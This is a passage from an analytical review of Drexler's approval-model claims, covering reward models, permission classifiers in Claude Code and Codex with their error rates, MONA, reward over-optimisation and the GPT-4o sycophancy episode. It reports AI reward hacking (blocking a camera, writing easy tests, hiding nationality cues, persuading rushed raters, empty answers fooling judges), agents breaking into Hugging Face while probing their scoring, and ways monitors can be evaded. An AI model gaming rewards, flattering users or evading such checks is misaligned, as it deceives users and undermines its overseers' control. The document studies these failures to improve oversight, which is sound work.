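The released DeepSeek-V4 model is a step further away from those judgments. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to match the probabilities they give to each next token. Any effect of predicted approval on the specialists reaches users through this imitation. DeepSeek does not run the final round of mixed reinforcement learning that it used for the previous version.

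Moonshot also began with human preferences, using a mix of public and in-house preference data to teach Kimi K2 to act as a critic. According to its Kimi website, the company keeps updating the critic during training, using tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot hopes that a critic that gets better at recognising a correct proof will also get better at judging a research report. For safety, Moonshot used one model to invent attacks and another to judge whether each had succeeded, using a rubric for that type of attack.

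Some rewards used to train agents have even less to do with approval. Kimi K2.5 can divide a job among many copies of itself, and the reward formula on the Kimi website has three parts. The first encourages the model to create copies that work in parallel, the second depends on how many of them finish, and the third measures the result of the whole task. Only the third could include a judgment of whether people would like the outcome. The first two count for less as training goes on.

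The leading American companies disclose less about their reward signals. After withdrawing an update that flattered users, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It did not say how it weights these signals.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper about GPT-5's safety training, describes multiplying an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety gets 0.18, less than a cautious answer that scores 0.3 and 1.0. An answer that scores zero for safety gets nothing however helpful it is, whereas under an ordinary rubric's weighted sum, enough helpful content can make up for a dangerous passage.

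Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in selected character traits. In January 2026 the company published a new, much longer constitution, which it said Claude uses to rank possible responses for training. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) mentions verifiable rewards and generative reward models but describes neither in detail.

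Several facts that would help to judge claim 4 are therefore missing, such as who supplied the human judgments and how often the AI critics disagree with people. Publishing a model's parameters does not reveal these facts. For example, NVIDIA, which hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the methods used to collect and label that model's training data as undisclosed.

### Answers, acts and the source of the judgment

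Nearly all these systems judge an answer, while Drexler wanted predictions about acts and events. Training for agents has narrowed this difference a little. DeepSeek's critic can judge a whole sequence of steps, not just a final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes SEAgent, a system for training computer-using agents, in which a separate model describes how the screen changes and rewards individual actions. This is closer to judging events, but its main purpose is to check whether the agent is completing its task. An agent could correctly carry out every step of booking the cheapest hotel when the family had asked for one near a hospital.

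The standards also come from a narrower group than Drexler imagined. He wanted to draw them from the whole record of human opinion, but a company that writes a constitution or a rubric decides which parts of that record count. If the company publishes its principles, outsiders can read them and object, which is an advantage over copying popular opinion. The critic still predicts approval by the company's standards, and the people affected may judge differently.

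Drexler doubted that explicit rules would be adequate for tasks that need a broad understanding of what people want. Constitutional AI and rubrics partly avoid this objection because a model with broad knowledge interprets the rules. The study of votes and editors' choices by Spangher and colleagues suggests that this approach has limits. In every field they tested, written criteria left out part of what made people's preferences predictable.

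### Predicted approval as a prior

The formula that balances the score against drift makes it possible to say exactly what role predicted approval has in training. If reinforcement learning succeeds completely, the result is

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the model originally writes a threatening message to the landlord 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the polite one 1 point higher. The probability of the polite message rises to 45% if β is 0.5, and to over 99.9% if β is 0.1.

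This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior is multiplied by the weight of new evidence. Here the prior is the model's earlier behaviour, and predicted approval overrides it. Drexler instead treated a general model of approval as the prior and an operator's specific approvals as the evidence, and he wanted that prior to be strong. In current training, β sets the prior's strength, and a weight as small as the 0.001 mentioned earlier lets the predicted-approval score dominate.

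Predicted approval acts as a prior inside the reward model. The model starts from a pretrained network that already contains much of what people have written about threats and politeness, so a few thousand comparisons can teach it to judge messages that no rater has seen. DeepSeek's claim to need few human annotations relies on the same effect. This is close to Drexler's suggestion that general knowledge of approval could help a system generalise from specific approvals.

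The other is the rubric generator. If it adds a temporary heater to the criteria when the tenant never mentioned one, it is using general knowledge of what people want to fill in an objective, much as Drexler proposed for design services. But it does this for one answer at a time, and its suggestions then become part of a target for the model to maximise.

Developers have not measured how much safer either of these makes a system. The crowdworkers' ratings in *Constitutional AI* show that AI feedback can make an assistant less harmful, but they do not separate the effect of the critic's general knowledge from that of the subsequent training.

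### The critic and the model it trains

Drexler pictured an approval model as a stable component with a single function. The reward models of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 fit that description, and *CriticGen* (2026) still describes training on learned rewards as typically separating evaluation from generation. *Reward Engine* comes closest to the development practice he recommended. It tests a reward on counterexamples before use, repairs it, checks that each repair still handles earlier cases correctly, and then freezes it while another system relies on it.

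In Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, the model grades its own outputs. This saves the companies from training and running a second large model, and the critic improves as the model does. But the model and the critic may have the same blind spots. A model that has not learned that an eviction notice should not open with a joke may write one that does, then give it a high score. Strimling and colleagues found that even models from different companies tended to make the same errors about everyday norms, and the overlap is likely to be greater when a model grades itself.

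Moonshot's verifiable tasks may help the critic stay accurate about mathematics and code, but no unit test can correct it on whether a tenant would find a letter humiliating.

Drexler's own terms allow a defence of self-grading. He defines services by what they do and leaves their implementation open, so one network could provide a writing service in one role and a judging service in another. But he also wanted to divide work among components to make faults easier to isolate, and dividing it between two roles that share all their parameters helps much less with this.

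### Whether approval models came before agents

Some capable agents already existed when Drexler's report appeared. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had beaten professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II. But AlphaStar could only play that game, and Drexler was concerned with advanced agents that could plan and act across many parts of life.

As Drexler predicted, useful models of human approval came before general agents. Reward models for language were useful by early 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Constitutional AI followed that December. Companies then spent several years turning chatbots into agents that could complete long tasks with software. By 2025 Moonshot was presenting Kimi K2 chiefly as a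 model for agents, and DeepSeek's training system for its 2026 models can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computer environments at once.

Drexler expected this order because, he argued, automated AI research could produce very advanced machine learning without agents. In practice, approval models arrived early partly because they were a step towards agents. Approval models and general agents both grew out of pretrained language models, and companies needed reward models to make those language models follow instructions, which is one of the first things an agent has to do.

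His other point, that a predictor of approval need not be an agent, also holds. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer, outputs a number and stops. A generative reward model writes a longer assessment but still has only that one bounded task. Developers may still prefer to give the task to the agent itself, as DeepSeek-V4 shows, so an approval model can exist before agents do and then cease to be independent once agents are available.

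Claim 4 is partly met. General knowledge of human approval helps reward models generalise and helps rubric generators fill in objectives, but developers mainly use predicted approval as a target and have not measured what it adds to safety when used as a prior. Claim 7 is also partly met. Useful approval models came before capable general agents and need not be agents themselves, but some leading developers have merged the two, and nobody has shown that having approval models first made agents safer.

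## Using predicted approval to check an agent's actions and decide when to ask a person

An approval model can also judge an agent's actions before they take effect. This is closer to what Drexler described than using approval as a training target. He claimed that predictions of approval could constrain an agent's plans and actions where someone has predicted the consequences (claim 5), and that a system should ask a person when it expects people to care about an action but is unsure whether they would approve (claim 6). Both claims became much easier to test in 2026, when AI companies began to let a model decide whether a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, may act without the user's permission.

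### Predicting approval and predicting events

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's server runs short of disk space and proposes to delete all backups more than three months old. Whether people would approve depends on what the deletion leads to, so the chance of disapproval is a sum over the possible outcomes:

P(disapproval) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × P(disapproval given the outcome)

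The approval model provides only the probability of disapproval given each outcome, so another part of the system has to predict the outcomes. Drexler makes this distinction twice in his report.

If the agent planned to delete the backups so that nobody could compare its work with earlier versions, a competent approval model would reject the plan because it reveals a bad intention. But suppose the agent is only trying to free space, and an unnoticed fault has made all the recent backups unreadable. The approval model receives a description of a routine clean-up, correctly predicts that people would accept what is described, and allows the deletion. The company loses its only working copies. The model would have predicted outrage if the description had mentioned this loss.

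Suppose a monitoring tool reports a 4% chance that the recent backups are unreadable. The approval model predicts a 99% chance of disapproval if they are unreadable and a 1% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of disapproval is 0.04 × 0.99 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 5%. Without the tool's forecast, the system would have used 1%, so better information about the backups raises the estimate about fivefold without any change to the approval model.

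Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much difference such information makes. A coding agent's command often starts another program, so the text of the command may not show what will happen. In their example, a user asks the agent to remove temporary files and rebuild some software. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks, each involving a tool with hidden harmful behaviour, and paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. They then varied the information about the command's effects that they gave the approver, a language model.

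| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The trial run is part of Caper, the researchers' own system. Caper saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and sends the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

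Predicted effects reduced harm at least as much as observed effects, but they left the approver so unsure that it still blocked most of the matching harmless tasks. With observed effects, it could tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. This is good evidence for Drexler's distinction, because the approver's judgment stayed the same and only its information about events changed.

However, seeing an action's effects does not make up for an approver's poor judgment. When the researchers showed observed effects to a weaker approver, its wrong blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A trial run also shows only immediate effects in one place. In the backup example, it would list the deleted files without revealing that they were the only readable copies. Restoring a saved state also cannot recall a sent email.

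### The cost of asking

Drexler recommends "routine but cost-sensitive recourse to human advice" but gives no formula. The simplest version compares expected costs. The agent should ask if

p × C > A

where p is the chance of disapproval, C is the cost of doing something people disapprove of, and A is the cost of interrupting someone. For the backups, p is 5%. If C is 100 and A is 2, going ahead has an expected cost of 5, so the agent should ask. With the earlier estimate of 1%, the expected cost would have been only 1, and the agent would have gone ahead.

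The agent can also drop the plan. If freeing the space is worth 10 and p is the chance that people would disapprove, dropping the plan has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), because the benefit counts as lost only if people would have approved. At a 5% chance of disapproval, this loss is 9.5, and asking still has the smallest expected loss. At 90%, it is 1, which is less than the loss from asking. With these numbers, the agent should go ahead below 2%, ask between 2% and 80%, and drop the plan above 80%. This matches Drexler's advice to ask when approval is uncertain.

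His idea of concern corresponds to C. In the storeroom example, the agent may have a 50% chance of picking a colour that people dislike, but if C is only 1, the expected loss is 0.5 and the agent need not ask. When C is smaller than A, the agent never needs to ask, whatever the chance of disapproval. A system that predicts concern well can therefore decide in many cases whether to ask, even if it predicts approval badly.

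This calculation assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If people catch only a fraction r of the actions they would reject on reflection, asking is worthwhile only if r × p × C > A, which for the backups means r has to be above 40%.

### Permission checks in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and some turned the checks off. In auto mode, a language model decides for them.

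The system does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits to files inside the project. Most other actions go to the model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons at length about the same information before deciding whether to block it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. This should also help with the sensitivity to tone described earlier, since the classifier doesn't receive the agent's cheerful descriptions of its plans.

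OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may do something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this reviewer's work with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex performed 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

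Both companies have published error rates:

| Product | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% allowed |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% allowed |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% allowed |
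| Codex | Synthetic attacks using instructions planted in outside content | 0.7% allowed |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% blocked |

The companies used different tests, so the figures do not show which check is better. The most realistic test of dangerous actions is also the smallest, with only 52 cases, so its measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

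These checks are limited approval models. They combine a company's policy on harmful actions with a judgment about what the user has permitted, while Drexler wanted predictions of what people in general would accept. For example, a landlord might tell an agent to post publicly that a tenant is behind on rent. The landlord has clearly given permission, but the tenant would object. Anthropic's policy protects other people in some ways, such as by blocking changes to shared systems, but the classifier has no general model of their views.

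Many people now use these products. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual paid plans and its Team plan (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported that most use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, already took place with Auto-review on.

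### Clear and unclear permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when the same action is permitted and when it is forbidden. A refund, for instance, may be allowed while an employee's authority is active but forbidden after the company withdraws that authority. The researchers gave eight reviewing set-ups the relevant policy and evidence for 160 cases, half of which involved permitted actions.

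Two set-ups judged every case correctly. The others made mistakes, and one that used a model trained to detect unsafe content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Detecting unsafe content evidently helps little in judging whether an action is permitted, because an unauthorised refund looks as harmless as an authorised one.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the researchers required a second model to agree with the best one. The second model prevented one wrong approval but rejected 171 valid requests. Counting only the harmful actions stopped would make this look like an improvement.

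Permission is harder to judge when the user is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests that left the exact target or scope unclear, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer where several people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

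Ji and colleagues designed these requests to be difficult and warn against comparing the results with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. But they also ran the same model on the same requests without the check. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% with the check, so the benefit was small for vague requests.

Wu and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference on 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm. An agent with no check caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's own product may perform differently.

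A capable model can tell what a clearly stated permission allows, but it has much more trouble working out what a vague request allows. Drexler would have the system ask a person about the vague cases.

### How often to ask

None of these tests directly compares how well a model predicts concern with how well it predicts approval. The best evidence on this part of claim 6 comes from Anthropic's analysis of the dangerous actions its classifier had allowed. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to important infrastructure, but had wrongly treated something the user said as consent to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

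Drexler expected this pattern, in which concern is easier to recognise than approval. Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of what would happen if the system asked the user about every action flagged by the quick first check. That check missed only 6.6% of the actions that went too far, compared with 17% for the full process, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the user would have to answer about 850 unnecessary questions, whereas the full process wrongly blocks about 40.

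Anthropic chose to have its agent ask the user much less often. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or it may ask the user. The system returns control to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Drexler's proposal requires weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking a person, but neither this rule nor the classifier's yes-or-no verdict does so.

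The main argument for asking rarely is that people check badly. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If the person in the backup example checked this badly, asking would be worth only 0.136 × 5, or about 0.7. That is less than the penalty of 2 for asking, so the agent would do better not to ask.

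The testers also became less careful as the requests mounted up. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unnecessary questions therefore make later answers less useful, which supports Drexler's warning against overuse.

However, the testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake wouldn't have damaged their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The experiment also doesn't show how carefully people would answer if an agent asked only a few questions that mattered. In Anthropic's data from real use, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a series of individual commands.

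Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is more realistic than the experiment's, but a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different kinds of work than people who use auto mode.

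### Approving each step in training

A permission check leaves the agent unchanged. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead built approval of individual steps into the agent's training. Their co-author Rohin Shah had summarised Drexler's report in 2019.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It addresses multi-step strategies for exploiting a flaw in the reward that an overseer might not recognise from any single step. In the simplest test, an agent moves around a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The camera ends the task when it detects a box in the hole, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both.

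If the intended route takes five moves, the agent earns 0.95. If the trick takes 15, it earns 1.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the trick because it gives the early move that blocks the camera credit for the reward that comes later. MONA changes what each action earns credit for:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

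The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later. Blocking the camera lowers the immediate reward by 0.01 and gets no approval from an overseer who expects the agent to deliver one box. Training therefore doesn't reward the trick, even if the overseer has never thought of it. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can understand why each step is useful.

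Two other experiments used versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that poor programs would pass them. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the other, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, without naming them, and used those hints in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance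 fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The trick reappeared when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the resulting loan decision, instead of asking whether the summary looked useful. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. So approval used in training has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what actually happens.

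This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that observed effects make a permission check much more accurate, because nobody trained their agent on the approver's verdicts. It had therefore not learned to produce effects that the approver would like.

If an individual action is bad but wins the overseer's approval, MONA does not prevent it. MONA may also keep an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. Their results support the idea that predicted approval can constrain plans, but the experiments were small.

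### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

A capable model may correctly judge that an action is bad and still perform it. In 2023, this possibility was central to a dispute about whether language models had weakened older arguments that AI is dangerous.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, made his case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Earlier writers had stressed how hard it would be to specify what people value. In a 2007 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building, which satisfies the request as stated.

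Barnett pointed out that people could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome like this was acceptable and usually get a sensible answer. In effect, developers had a usable specification of ordinary human judgment, and he thought people should therefore worry less about that part of the problem. Developers would still need to make powerful systems act on such judgments, so he did not claim that the whole problem was solved.

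Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Barnett had misread the older arguments. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn what people want, because that knowledge helps it predict the world, but they worried about what the machine would pursue. Bensinger had made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

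Much of the dispute was about what the earlier texts meant. On the practical question, both sides are partly right. An approval model that people can query is more useful than the same knowledge inside an agent where they can't query it, because engineers can use the model to build a permission check. But its judgments affect an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on them or something else enforces them.

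Drexler's 2023 defence of his forecast assumed a version of this condition, since he was discussing a system that "at least attempts to serve humans". If an agent doesn't attempt this, his proposal needs an outside check that the agent can't ignore, such as the AI monitors in his original report.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the outside check matters by testing YoloFS, an existing system that shows an agent what its command has changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% when Caper's independent approver reviewed the changes before they became final. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but showing the agent what it had changed was clearly not enough to make it correct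 its mistakes.

An outside check also has limits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

This problem arose in practice twice in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

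Ignorance of what people would approve of can't easily explain all of this. A capable model could probably have predicted that a company would object to having an internal report published, so such cases give some support to the view of Yudkowsky and his colleagues that knowing what people want is not enough. They are much weaker evidence that models have goals opposed to human interests. Anthropic attributes its examples to overeager attempts to help and honest mistakes, and wrote that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice.

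Claim 5 is partly met because companies now use models to block many harmful actions before they happen. However, these checks mainly cover coding agents, and their measured benefit ranges from small to large. Claim 6 is also partly met because one widely used classifier is better at recognising danger than at recognising consent. However, the products do not use that difference to decide when to ask a person.

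## When training pushes a system to maximise predicted approval

A permission check usually judges plans from an agent that nobody has trained to get past it. When developers train a system on predicted approval, each round makes high-scoring answers more common, including those scored highly by mistake. Claim 8 is that separating development from use protects approval models from perverse feedback loops. But the best-documented loops involve training itself and the people who rate the answers.

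### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimise harder for a reward model's score. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Increasing n optimises more strongly for the score.

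Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test much smaller reward models. They then used a small model's scores to select answers and checked how the large model rated them.

For best-of-n selection, true quality followed this curve:

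true quality = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the measure of drift described earlier. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the damage builds up. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives:

| d | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
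| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2. By d = 4 the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, although the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d replacing the second d in the formula.

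Random error in the scores explains only part of this. If the variance of true quality is three times the variance of the error, an answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 3 points better than average. That is still an improvement, and error of this kind would never make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers in that data were usually better, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selection then keeps favouring longer answers after extra length stops helping.

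Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some developers train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits this method well, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

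### Drift penalties, more data and fresh labels

The usual defence is the drift penalty described earlier. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping training early. The model drifted less, but for the same amount of drift, its answers were no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DeepSeek took the more direct route by using reward models only near the end of DeepSeek-R1's training. Both methods limit the damage from the reward model's mistakes without correcting them. They also measure how far a model has moved but not in which direction, and some small changes can alter behaviour a great deal. For example, a model that learns to open every reply by telling users they were right has hardly moved by this measure.

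A better reward model allows a harder push, but the gains from more data come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the researchers trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory and experiments suggest that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

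√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The reason is that picking a good answer resembles picking the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

Under the bare formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should set the drift penalty so that K grows with ln M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the divergence by about 2.3. A looser limit risks over-optimisation, and a tighter one wastes some of the data.

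The experiments ruled out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. They distinguished less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M, which fitted the results for the smallest model about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the scores, and no people took part. The rule therefore still needs to be tested under ordinary conditions.

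Developers can also collect fresh labels as the model changes. Raters compare its new answers, and the developers train a new reward model on those comparisons before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve for true quality, d(a − b ln d), where d is the distance covered. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, covering a distance of 6 in one stretch gives a true quality of about 0.6. Covering it in three stretches of 2, with a new reward model for each, gives about 1.3 per stretch, or 3.9 in all.

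This very large gain was calculated, not measured in an experiment. Gao and colleagues assumed that a and b stay the same from one stretch to the next and that the distances add up. They expected the formula to fail if the stretches were too short, but left finding that limit to later researchers.

Developers can also use several reward models. If three of them score an answer 9, 8 and 2, a cautious developer can use the 2 and treat the disagreement as a warning. Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier tests of such ensembles. One found that they help, and the other found that they reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Comparing scores won't reveal a mistake that all the models make, and models often make the same mistakes, as the tests on everyday norms showed.

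### When the raters are wrong

The experiments described so far used an AI model's judgments in place of people's. Real developers have a further problem, because the labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They give the example of a simulated robot hand from the 2017 experiments on learning from human feedback, which was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to position itself so that it only looked to the human judges as if it was grasping it.

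In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They trained models on feedback in the usual way, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Some answers were about long reading passages, and others were computer programs. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

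Training rewarded answers that seemed right, and a well-argued wrong answer can seem as right as a correct one. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The time limit made the judges easier to fool, but commercial raters also work quickly, and the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even though they only had to read them.

Collecting more labels does not help when raters can't see the flaw in an answer, because they will mislabel it again and the new reward model will learn the error more thoroughly. Raters need to produce more accurate labels, which they could do with, for example, more time, better tools or an AI critic that points out possible errors.

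### When the grader is an AI system

Replacing human raters with AI graders avoids the problems of fatigue and haste, but the trained model can exploit the AI graders instead, as happened in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

Some AI graders have crude weaknesses. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which an AI judge compared a language model's answers to problems with the correct ones. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short opening promising to work through the question step by step. The judge often marked this as correct. The researchers found that other judges, including leading general models, could make similar mistakes.

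They then added empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, which nearly eliminated the error. This is a small version of Drexler's proposal to invite people to "fool the AI" and train on the results, except that the model under training found the hard case itself. The method works for weaknesses that developers have noticed, but a persuasive wrong answer may be harder to notice than an empty one, even when someone looks.

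Capable models may also try to work out how a grader behaves. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could. By 2026 this was no longer a remote possibility. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored. Because this happened in a test rather than in training, it doesn't show that training on predicted approval taught them to do it. But an approval model is much harder to rely on when it judges an agent that can investigate the scoring system than when it judges an answer picked from a list.

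### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on approval was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The answers flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

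OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

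Adding a new reward can change which answer training favours. For example, a user might ask whether he was right to leave his sister to clear their late mother's flat alone. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The model's knowledge of families and the separate rewards are the same in both cases.

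OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The case is therefore good evidence that a combination of rewards can produce sycophancy, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

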